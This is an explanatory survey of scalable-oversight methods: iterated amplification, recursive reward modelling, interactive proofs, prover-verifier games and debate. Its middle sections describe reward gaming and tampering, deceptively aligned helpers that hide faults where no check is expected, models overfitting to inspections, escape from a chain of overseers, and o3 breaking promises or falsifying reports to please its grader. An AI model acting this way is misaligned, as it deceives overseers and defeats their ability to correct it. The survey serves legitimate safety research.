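In iterated amplification, the base case is a model X that has learned to answer the easy questions a human H can answer alone. If X is aligned, H and several copies of X should together give good answers, and the next version of X learns from those.

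All three parts can fail. The base case is not safe even in ordinary conversation, where people's ratings contributed to the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o. The second part can fail if the helper has no harmful aim but lacks skill, or if it detects a flaw but does not convey it, as sometimes happened with OpenAI's early critics. The third part, training, can fail even with a correct reward. Leike and colleagues call this the reward-result gap, which can arise when the agent explores too little or training stops too early.

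Induction also requires each statement to be exactly true, whereas a trained agent is at best nearly aligned. What matters is how much of one agent's error the next one inherits. Suppose that each round multiplies the inherited error by *c* and adds a fresh error *f*:

errorₖ = *c* × errorₖ₋₁ + *f*

If *c* is 0.5 and *f* is 1%, the error settles at no more than 2%, however many rounds follow. If *c* is 1.5 and *f* is still 1%, an initial error of 1% grows to about 32% after six rounds. Leike and colleagues leave open which case applies. They say the argument by induction works only if there is a limit to how much error accumulates. They suggest reducing mistakes by using ensembles of agents and by training agents to look for errors and counteract them.

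### How small errors multiply

Suppose that every answer depends on two subanswers, each of those depends on two more, and so on down to a base level of questions that need no help. Each answer also has a fresh 1% chance of going wrong. Six levels above the base, a single answer rests on 64 base answers and 62 in between, which makes 127 answers in all, including itself. It is right only if all 127 are free of fresh errors, and the probability of that is

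0.99¹²⁷ ≈ 28%.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake in one answer does not change the chance of a mistake in another. It also assumes that any wrong subanswer makes the answer above it wrong. A person combining the subanswers might notice that one makes no sense, which would improve the result.

One remedy is voting. H asks three copies of the model each subquestion and takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only when at least two copies fail, which happens about 0.03% of the time when each copy fails 1% of the time. Another remedy is a check that finds and corrects most mistakes before anyone uses the answer. The results at the sixth level are:

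| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No voting or checking | 28% |
| A check that corrects nine in ten fresh errors | 88% |
| Voting, with independent errors | 99% |
| Voting, when all three copies share half of the errors | 53% |
| Voting, when all three copies share all of the errors | 28% |

If errors are independent, voting keeps accuracy at about 99% at every level, but it requires six subanswers per question instead of two. This works only if the rate of new errors is below about 4.7%. Above that, new errors arise faster than voting can remove them. At a rate of 10%, accuracy falls to about 7% by the sixth level.

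The last two rows of the table are more realistic for iterated amplification, because H consults copies of a single model. If the model learned in training that a certain kind of tram costs half its real price, all three copies will probably repeat the mistake, and the vote will be unanimous. Similarly, the ensembles that Leike and colleagues propose help only if their members make different mistakes, which is less likely if all the agents are copies of one model, as the same paper suggests they could be.

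Shared errors do leave more of the final answers completely right. When a single misconception makes many of the 127 answers wrong at once, the errors are concentrated in fewer cases. In the extreme case, where all 127 answers are right or wrong together, the final answer is right 99% of the time, but comparing the copies' answers would not reveal any of the remaining failures.

A check against facts can catch errors that every copy shares. Christiano and colleagues included such a check in one of the programs they wrote to play the part of H. To find the length of a route from *x* to *y*, the program queried X for the first stop, then looked up whether a link from *x* to that stop existed. If not, it returned a question mark instead of an answer. It would have done so even if every copy of X had agreed on the stop. But the lookup could not show whether a linked stop was on the shortest route,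 and most questions about a transit plan have no such lookup.

### Accuracy at each depth in 2018

Christiano and colleagues trained X to compute powers of a permutation. They measured the accuracy of X and of the amplified system separately at each depth, from squares and cubes up to powers 32 through 63.

Accuracy dropped slightly at two points in every level. X was always less accurate than the amplified system, because it was learning to imitate that system. The amplified system was slightly less accurate than X had been one level below, because it needed several correct answers from X. For example, if X gets 99% of sixth powers right, two answers in a row will both be right about 98% of the time.

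The method still learned the task despite these losses, and accuracy did not collapse as it does in the 127-answer example. That example assumes that every level keeps making fresh errors at the same rate, but in the experiment the errors at the lower levels shrank as training continued. The amplified system quickly reached almost perfect accuracy on squares and cubes, which it could compute without X, and this improved the training labels at each higher level in turn. If the fresh error rate in the example fell from 1% to 0.1%, accuracy at the sixth level would rise from 28% to 88%.

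The researchers also protected the training from sudden changes. When X served as a helper, they used an average of its parameters over about 1,000 training batches instead of its latest parameters. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable. They moved on to larger permutations only when X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data, and accuracy dropped each time the size increased.

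The experiment shows that errors need not accumulate when a model can learn each level almost perfectly. The model could do this here because every lookup returned a correct fact. If the answers depended on a person's judgement, more training would only make the model reproduce that person's mistakes more closely.

### Rewards that an agent can exploit

Voting and averaging reduce random errors. The errors that reinforcement learning produces are not random, because it searches for whatever earns a high score, including ways to exploit mistakes in the scoring. Leike and colleagues divide the resulting failures into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. For example, a flaw in the video game *Super Mario World* lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an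 agent could in theory use it to give itself a higher score.

Leike and colleagues call reward gaming possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling, and they reproduce an Atari experiment that shows it clearly. Researchers trained a reward model, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The score the reward model gave the agent kept rising while the agent's real score in the game plummeted.

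Language models also learn to exploit loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training environments with built-in flaws. One let the model tamper with its reward, and another let it evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

The usual remedy, feedback throughout training, works only if the user notices the exploit. But in recursive reward modelling, the user often sees the agent's work only through a helper's reports. If the agent finds a loophole that makes the helper report favourably, the user's feedback may never correct it.

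### Helpers that favour the agent they judge

The most serious threat to the argument by induction is a helper that only appears to be aligned. For any training method, Hubinger distinguishes outer alignment, which is whether people would like a model that really pursued the training objective, from inner alignment, which is whether the trained model does pursue it. A model may instead be deceptively aligned, meaning that it has a different goal and performs well in training only because poor performance would lead the developers to change it.

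The assistant that reports on fantasy novels might describe single chapters accurately, because the user can read a chapter and compare, but leave out serious faults when it reports on whole novels by the next agent. All its feedback in training would have been good, so the base case would seem to hold. The user would then reward the novelist for faulty books, and the novelist might later help to evaluate a third agent.

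If the assistant left out 1% of the important events at random, a user who spot-checked 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. But if it left events out only where it expected no check, 300 checks might find nothing. Asking three copies of the assistant would not help either, because all three would have the same goal. If the novelist was also a copy, the assistant could favour it without the two communicating.

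Hubinger points out that the helper models in recursive reward modelling could also work against one another. If they have different objectives for the final output, they might compete for control over it, which would make the system less useful as well as less safe.

### Checking the model while it trains

Hubinger analysed a version of iterated amplification in which the amplified system also inspects the model. Whenever the developers update the version of X used as the imitation target, H and copies of X check the new model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. They can use transparency tools, which reveal some of what happens inside a model, and search for inputs that make it misbehave.

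The overseer in this scheme is always at least as strong as the systems that X learned to imitate, but it may not be stronger than X itself. X may find a more compact way to do what the amplified system does, and so become more capable than the systems it imitated. Even a stronger overseer could miss deception, because hiding it may be easier than finding it.

Timing is another weakness. X trains for a while between inspections, and if it becomes deceptive in that time, it may have learned to disguise its reasoning before the next one. Hubinger's proposed remedy is relaxed adversarial training, which makes the inspection part of the training objective. In outline, X learns to minimise

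distance from the amplified system's answer + λ × estimated probability of catastrophe,

where the amplified system makes the estimate and the constant λ sets how much it counts. The aim is to push X away from deception throughout training, so that it never develops and nobody has to detect it afterwards.

Because deception is hard to recognise directly, the overseer could instead check for a simpler property that rules it out. Hubinger's main candidate is myopia. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, rather than by the answer's consequences. It would have no reason to give a pleasing answer today to gain influence later.

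This is harder to arrange in recursive reward modelling, where an agent may earn its reward for a long series of actions and so has to consider the later effects of each one. The overseer would have to confirm that the agent ignores everything after the series ends, which Hubinger thinks could be much harder than confirming that it ignores everything after a single answer.

The remedy is also risky, because training X to pass an inspection may teach it to pass without having the property the inspection is meant to confirm. Hubinger calls this overfitting to the oversight signal. It is the same problem as in the Atari case, with the overseer's estimate of danger in place of the reward model's score. The remedy, like the original inspections, therefore depends on the overseer's ability to recognise a disguised model.

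### Chains of overseers

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a chain of overseers would succeed. In its model, a trusted "Guard" oversees a stronger "Houdini" that tries to escape oversight. If the Guard wins, the Houdini becomes the trusted Guard for a still stronger system. The chain succeeds only if the Guard wins every time, so its probability of success is the product of the Guard's chances of winning each step.

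They rate skill with Elo scores, which come from chess. If a Guard has score *G* and a Houdini has score *H*, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A player who is 400 points ahead wins ten games out of eleven. Each system has a general score for overall ability and separate scores for playing Guard and for playing Houdini in a particular game.

Adding steps to a chain makes each step easier but creates another chance to fail. Suppose the target system is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Whether a longer chain helps then depends on which role the game favours:

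| Number of steps | Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal general ability | Neither role has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 58% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 56% | 3.2% |

Two steps are best when the game favours the Guard. When it favours neither side, overseeing the target directly is best, though the chance of success is only one in eleven. A recursive method therefore needs tasks on which overseeing is easier than deceiving, and adding more steps does not create that advantage.

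Engels and colleagues then had language models such as GPT-4o play four games and measured how skill in each role grew with general ability. From these measurements, they estimated the success rate of the best chain when the target is 400 points above the first Guard:

| Game | The Guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
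| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The rate for debate is much higher than the others but barely above the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random. The rates fall further for stronger targets.

The games also differ in who benefits from greater ability. In Wargames and in the main test of debate, stronger models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the Houdini much more. The stronger models were more likely to write a malicious change that worked at all, but they were no better at hiding it.

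These numbers are a first attempt to quantify the risk and do not predict what would happen in real training. The researchers played only single steps, then calculated the odds for a chain by multiplying the single-step results as if the steps were independent. The product is misleading if a Houdini that wins one round can help the next, or if all the Guards share a blind spot. The models behaved deceptively because a prompt told them to, and the debaters had no opportunity to cooperate against the judge.

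### Models that side with their grader

A model can become an unreliable helper without hiding any long-term plan, just by learning to produce whatever its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning encourages this. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish such a model from an aligned one, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

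The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which described the grader as preferring one thing and the users or developers as preferring the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Any difference in how the two copies behaved showed whose preferences the model followed.

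They applied this method to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, a version without safety training. In most of the tests, the preferences were about harmless programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later stages sided more with the grader against the users, OpenAI's leadership or the law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the results changed much less between stages.

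Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

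The late model was more honest than the other model when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but much less honest when it believed the opposite. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

The evidence for a trend comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, so the trend may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reported on 4 December that an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model, found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they had to adjust the invented documents many times before the method worked reliably. From these two results, it is unclear which kinds of training produce reward-seeking.

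*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in simulations that a trait can spread during training without being rewarded, as long as it tends to accompany behaviour that is. *Physics of RL*, an online post, uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because thinking about the grader is useful in every environment. If so, the general-purpose assistants that recursive reward modelling needs would be especially prone to it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common.

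Recursive reward modelling trains every agent on evaluations, so the finding applies directly to it. A reward-seeking A₁ would report faults accurately as long as it believed accurate reports earned reward. When A₁ helps to judge A₂, the user can no longer check every report, and A₁ may report what it expects the user to approve of. The second part of the inductive argument would then fail, even though A₁ had done everything its training rewarded. Iterated amplification is less exposed to this problem as long as X learns by imitation rather than from rewards.

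Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to make training less effective at removing bad behaviour. Penalising a reward-seeking model for a lie may teach it only that this grader penalises lies of this kind. Relaxed adversarial training could fail in the same way, because the model would treat the overseer's estimate of danger as another grader to satisfy.

Users could test a helper by planting faults for it to find, as OpenAI did when it inserted bugs to train CriticGPT. But a capable model may recognise the test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. A helper that could tell planted faults from real ones could report all the planted ones and still conceal the real ones.

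## How an interactive proof checks an untrusted prover

Unlike iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, an interactive proof does not rely on helpers that the overseer can trust. The verifier asks the prover questions under fixed rules, which make it very unlikely that any prover can get a false claim accepted.

### Completeness and soundness

A prover P and a verifier V both receive an input *x*, and P claims that *x* belongs to a set L. For example, *x* might be a map and L the set of maps without a round trip. The two exchange messages over several rounds. V may toss coins, and its questions can depend on the tosses and on P's earlier answers. At the end, V accepts or rejects the claim. V must run in polynomial time, while P may have unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues define the two properties that the protocol needs:

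- **Completeness.** If *x* is in L, there is an honest prover that makes V accept with probability 1.
- **Soundness.** If *x* is not in L, then whatever the prover does, V accepts with probability at most δ, the soundness error.

Either property is trivial without the other. A verifier that accepts everything is complete, and one that rejects everything is sound.

Soundness covers every possible prover, so nobody has to find out what the prover wants. The prover may be trying to deceive V, saying whatever it expects a grader to reward, or mistaken. It may know V's entire program, as long as it cannot predict the coin tosses. But soundness does not make a prover cooperate, and a prover can always get a true claim rejected by giving bad answers.

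The coin tosses are essential because without them the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance. The exchange would then prove no more than a written witness does. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares checking such a witness to reading a proof in a book, where the reader can't ask questions.

The soundness error does not have to be small at first, because V can repeat the protocol with new coin tosses and accept only if every run succeeds. If δ is 1/3, a false claim survives twenty runs with probability less than one in three billion. This calculation requires only that V's coin tosses be random, whereas voting among copies of a model depends on their errors being independent.

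### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised around 1990, shows how a few random questions can check a very long calculation. Take the polynomial

*g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*xy*,

and do all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The prover claims that the values of *g* add up to 4 when *x* and *y* each take the values 0 and 1. This is true, because the four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The verifier could easily add four numbers, but with 30 variables there would be more than a billion. The protocol avoids the addition:

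1. The prover leaves the first variable open, adds up the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, and sends the result, *g*(X, 0) + *g*(X, 1) = 4X. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total: 0 + 4 = 4.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and sends it to the prover. If 4X was correct, *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) must equal 4 × 5 = 20.
3. The prover sends *g*(5, Y) = 5 + 10Y. The verifier again adds the values at 0 and 1 and gets 5 + 15 = 20, as expected.
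4. The verifier picks another random number, say 3. If 5 + 10Y was correct, *g*(5, 3) must equal 35. The verifier calculates 5 + 2 × 5 × 3 = 35 and accepts.

Each round removes one variable, until the claim is about a single value of *g*. With 30 variables, the verifier would check 30 short polynomials and evaluate *g* once.

### How the verifier catches a lie

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 5. It cannot send the correct polynomial, 4X, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. It has to send a different line, such as 5X, which passes the first check because 0 + 5 = 5.

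Two different lines meet in at most one point, and 4X and 5X meet only at 0. If the verifier picks 0, the false line, 5X, gives the right value, and the prover can answer honestly from then on and have its original false claim accepted. If the verifier picks 5, the false line gives 25, while the true sum is 20. The prover now has to defend another false claim, so it might send 5 + 15Y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 25. If the verifier then picks 3, this line gives 50, but *g*(5, 3) is 35, so the verifier rejects.

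The prover gets at most one lucky number in each round, so it succeeds with a probability of at most

1/101 + (100/101) × (1/101) ≈ 2%.

More computing power would not help the prover, because two different lines can't meet twice. In general, the probability that a false claim passes is at most *nd*/*p*, where *n* is the number of variables, *d* is the maximum degree of the polynomials, and *p* is the prime modulus. With a prime close to 2⁶¹, the prover in this example would succeed less than once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

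### What a single prover can prove

Sum-check applies to logical claims once they are written as polynomials. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). Adding up the polynomial's values over every way of setting the variables to 0 or 1 gives the number of settings that make the formula true.

The prover can use sum-check to show that a map has no round trip, without a short written proof. The verifier writes a formula that is true exactly when its variables describe a round trip. If the modulus is larger than any possible count, the sum is 0 exactly when no such trip exists.

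Adi Shamir extended the method to formulas that alternate between "there is" and "for all", which can express whether the first player can force a win in a Go game of limited length. The class IP contains every problem that has an interactive proof, and Shamir's theorem, which *State of the Art Report* (2023) dates to 1992, is that

IP = PSPACE.

A polynomial-time verifier can therefore check the answer to any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Interactive proofs with a single prover work only for these problems, because an algorithm with that much memory can work through every possible exchange and calculate the best prover's chance of convincing the verifier.

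### Proofs with an affordable prover

The theorem limits the verifier's work but not the honest prover's. In the direct version of sum-check, a prover handling 100 variables would have to add about 10³⁰ terms. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* notes that such workloads limit the practical use of classical proofs, except where the prover already has something the verifier lacks, such as a witness.

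*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017, a later version of work from 2008) presents doubly-efficient proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. Soundness still holds against dishonest provers with unlimited time.

Their protocol treats the computation as a layered circuit, in which each layer uses results from the layer below (explained in Jin's 2024 lecture notes, *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*). The prover states the final output. A sum-check then reduces the claim about the top layer to a claim about a polynomial that encodes the next layer. Repeating this step down through the layers leaves a claim about only the original input, which the verifier can check directly.

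The verifier's work depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of layers. If a billion operations fit into 100 layers, the verifier runs short checks on each layer instead of repeating all the operations. The verifier saves less work when most steps of a computation must wait for earlier ones, because the circuit then has many layers.

An interactive argument is a related kind of protocol that guarantees soundness only against provers that run in polynomial time. This weaker guarantee often allows a more efficient protocol.

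### A question no human can answer

Sum-check ends with the verifier evaluating *g* at a random point. This is easy when *g* is a formula. But suppose *g*(*x*, *y*) is the score a transit planner gives a design for a new train line, where *x* is 1 if the line runs at night and 0 if not, and *y* is 1 if it runs underground and 0 if not.

The planner can score all four designs, but the verifier needs *g*(5, 3), the score of a line with a value of 5 for "runs at night" and 3 for "runs underground". No such line exists, so the planner can't provide that score.

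The number itself can be worked out from the planner's scores. If these are 0, 0, 1 and 3, as before, they determine the polynomial *x* + 2*xy*, and

*g*(5, 3) = 8 × *g*(0, 0) − 12 × *g*(0, 1) − 10 × *g*(1, 0) + 15 × *g*(1, 1) = 35.

But this calculation uses every score. With 30 yes-or-no features instead of two, the planner would have to score more than a billion designs, which is the work the protocol is meant to avoid. The prover could supply the result instead, but then the verifier would have to trust the prover.

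### Relativisation and Irving's heuristic

Theorists describe this obstacle in terms of oracles, the black boxes that stand for human judgement. A result relativises if it still holds when the prover and the verifier can both consult the same oracle, for any oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because with a randomly chosen oracle, a single prover can almost certainly prove less than an algorithm with polynomial memory and the same oracle can compute.

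Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that the theorem does hold if the verifier can also query a polynomial that extends the oracle to points such as (5, 3). Theorists say that such a result algebrises. A database can be extended this way, but a person serving as the oracle cannot answer the extra queries.

A better protocol would not remove the obstacle entirely. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient interactive proof works for all computations that consult an oracle. The difficulty arises when the result depends on all of the oracle's answers. Suppose the claim is that an odd number of 1,000 contract clauses are fair. A prover can reverse the result by lying about one clause, and a verifier who has a lawyer check ten clauses at random has a 1% chance of finding the lie.

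Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 debate paper, concluded from this that an interactive-proof result has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. He reasoned that people can answer questions, but nobody can write out their judgement as a circuit and extend it to new kinds of numbers. Chen et al. and Guan et al. both start from this rule. Researchers have looked for proofs that satisfy it by adding a second, competing prover, or by considering only computations that tolerate a few wrong answers from the oracle.

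Irving calls the rule only a heuristic, partly because he has not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result. He would welcome an exception, since methods that do not relativise are often more powerful. He also considers the condition necessary but not sufficient. A shared oracle represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of a machine's intuition. A protocol could therefore relativise and still require an AI system to find a flaw it cannot feasibly find.

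The rule also applies only when the verifier is a person or something similarly hard to describe mathematically. When a program can check the claim, the verifier can again use non-relativising methods such as sum-check.

### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verification program that the answer is correct. They call a model β-self-proving if the program accepts its answers with probability at least β on inputs drawn from a given distribution.

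This definition combines a success rate for the model, averaged over typical inputs as in an ordinary accuracy test, with soundness for the verifier, which applies to every input. A user cannot tell from a model's 99% accuracy whether a particular answer is correct, but a sound verifier can check that answer. If the soundness error is *s*, a β-self-proving model gives correct answers with probability at least β − *s*.

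Their experiment uses the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture by one of the paper's authors, works through the numbers 92 and 78. The model answers 2 and gives −11 and 13 as proof. The verifier checks that 2 divides both numbers and that

−11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2.

Any number that divides both 92 and 78 must also divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 2 and cannot be larger than 2. A prover that claimed the answer was 1 could not supply a proof, because adding multiples of two even numbers never gives 1. The soundness error is zero, and the verifier does not need to know the answer in advance.

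Amit and colleagues trained the model in two ways. In transcript learning, it imitates examples of successful proofs, which an honest prover has to supply. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. Reinforcement learning needs no example proofs, but the model must already sometimes produce proofs that the verifier accepts, or it has nothing to learn from.

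They used a small model with 6.3 million parameters and tested it on pairs of numbers up to 10,000:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, the model answered almost every question correctly but could prove only about three-fifths of its answers. The verifier would reject every wrong answer, but a user who relied on it would also have to discard many correct ones. Training with verifier feedback slowly increased the share of answers the model could prove, over about four million iterations.

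Showing the model intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder, worked much better. For 92 and 78, the remainders are 14, 8, 6 and 2. The model also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than its training examples showed.

The method requires a separate model for each task and a verifier proved to be sound. Such verifiers are hard to find. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their verifier feedback. Nathan Lambert and colleagues introduced the technique under that name in November 2024 to train the open model Tülu 3, and in 2025 other researchers applied it to medical reasoning, computer vision and robotics.

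These applications kept the reward but mostly lack the soundness guarantee. In his March 2026 lecture, Paradise said that verifiers "have rarely been provably sound". A typical one compares a final answer with a known solution or runs a program on some test cases. A wrong program can still pass the tests, and a model can learn to exploit this. Paradise lists this "verifier hacking" among the open problems, along with training a single model that can prove its answers to many different verifiers.

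### Games in which the verifier learns

When nobody can write a verification program, the verifier can be a model that learns how to check answers. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train one neural network, the verifier, to choose the correct answer, and a more powerful one, the prover, to persuade the verifier of a particular answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

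The order in which the prover and verifier choose their strategies matters. A verifier that commits first needs a method that withstands every prover, because the prover can look for weaknesses in it. If the prover commits first, the verifier only has to handle that one prover and may still be fooled by other tricks. In Paradise's analysis of the simplest version of the game, the equilibria (states in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy) match complete and sound proof systems exactly only when the verifier commits first.

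Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They wanted solutions that people could check easily, and used a smaller language model as the verifier in place of a person. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. Training alternates between teaching the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones and teaching the prover to convince the updated verifier.

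Kirchner and colleagues then asked people to judge the solutions under time pressure. As training continued, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, even though the prover had trained only against a small model. But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same training had also produced a model that was better at deceiving people.

Kirchner and colleagues' guarantee is much weaker than soundness in an interactive proof. They require the verifier to withstand only provers from the same family of models, and they tested it against a limited set of attacks. Their training also used known correct answers.

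Making solutions easy to check also reduced accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. According to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, the model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee avoid the loss by dividing the work. A solver learns to find correct answers, and a separate translator rewrites each solution so that the verifier can check it, keeping the same final answer. They tested this with Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and a verifier with 1.5 billion:

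| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. It must keep the answer even when the solver is wrong, so the training penalises it for making a wrong answer especially convincing. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. They suggest the single prover may have done badly partly because it had no space to reason before writing its proof.

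### Longer exchanges between models

The provers in these games send one message, which the verifier accepts or rejects. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) lets the verifier ask questions over several rounds. In theory, this expands the class of problems the protocol can check from NP to PSPACE. Adding a second prover that cannot communicate with the first expands it to NEXP, a larger class that includes claims with exponentially long witnesses.

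In one test, a verifier had to decide whether two networks of about ten points each were the same except for the labels on their points. The verifier could pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. Small verifier models that could not solve the task alone learned to solve it almost perfectly by questioning the prover. The single-message protocol did not help, because the verifier could not ask anything.

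The other test was closer to real oversight. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its written specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically introduced by changing about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, questioning one or two provers improved the verifier's accuracy by about 11% compared with a verifier trained alone.

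Part of this advantage may have come from how the lone verifier was trained. Training kept only the examples the verifier judged correctly, which reinforced its initial tendency to reject too many programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the correct ones during training, its accuracy rose sharply. They warn that the strong guarantees of complexity theory do not carry over to their trained models.

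A verifier can also fail because of how it was trained. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies verifiers that check a model's reasoning as the model writes it. Even a verifier trained on examples from a perfect verifier can fail when the model changes its reasoning in response to feedback, because the verifier then sees arguments unlike those in its training data. The paper describes a case in which a verifier that learns by interacting with the model succeeds where one that only imitates examples fails.

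### When the verifier makes mistakes

Some recent work uses existing language models without training them as provers or verifiers. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model defends an answer while another, the verifier, questions the first and then accepts or rejects the answer. The protocol is meant to identify reliable answers but offers no formal guarantee. It depends on the verifier's ability to confirm valid steps and notice errors before reaching its effort limit.

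That condition failed on the specialist questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Accepted answers were no longer clearly more accurate than rejected ones, and the verifier's verdicts were close to chance. Dividing an argument into small steps did not help a verifier that lacked the knowledge to judge them. Repeating the exchange might not help either, because a verifier that misunderstands the subject may make the same mistake each time. In a classical proof, repetition with new coin tosses reduces the error only because the verifier carries out every check correctly.

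*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers the same problem when a person reviews a model's answer. Zhang and Sedoc described such reviews as interactive proofs in 2025, but their guarantees assumed an ideal verifier and independent rounds of questioning. The 2026 paper allows for a reviewer who makes mistakes. It also distinguishes guarantees that limit false acceptances for every prover from those that limit only the average error over a set of tasks. A low average error offers little protection against a prover that can choose the arguments its reviewer is most likely to misjudge.

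## Debate between two provers, and arguments whose flaw cannot be found

Debate gives the verifier a second prover, which gains by refuting the first. In Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal, two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, up to a fixed limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both agents learn by playing against each other. Later papers call the agents Alice, who makes a claim, and Bob, who disputes it.

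*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. Alice has written a long change to a program, and Bob says that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing it step by step. Bob then disputes a single step, which calls a library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge then only has to look up a version number, without understanding the whole change.

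### Why debate reaches PSPACE

The proof that debate can settle any question in PSPACE is short. It uses formulas of the form

∃*x*₁ ∀*y*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*y*₂ … φ(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, …),

in which every variable is 0 or 1 and φ is quick to evaluate. A standard theorem allows anyone to rewrite a PSPACE question efficiently as the question of whether such a formula is true. The debate is then a game. Alice chooses the *x*'s and Bob the *y*'s, in the order in which they appear, and the judge evaluates φ once on the chosen values. Alice wins if the result is true.

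If the whole formula is true, Alice can always choose a value that keeps the rest of it true, whatever Bob does next, and if it is false, Bob can always choose a value that keeps it false. For example, ∃*x* ∀*y* (*x* ≠ *y*) is false, and Bob wins by copying Alice's value. If Bob chooses first, the formula becomes ∀*y* ∃*x* (*x* ≠ *y*), which is true, and Alice wins by choosing the other value. Debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, for the same reason that a single prover cannot.

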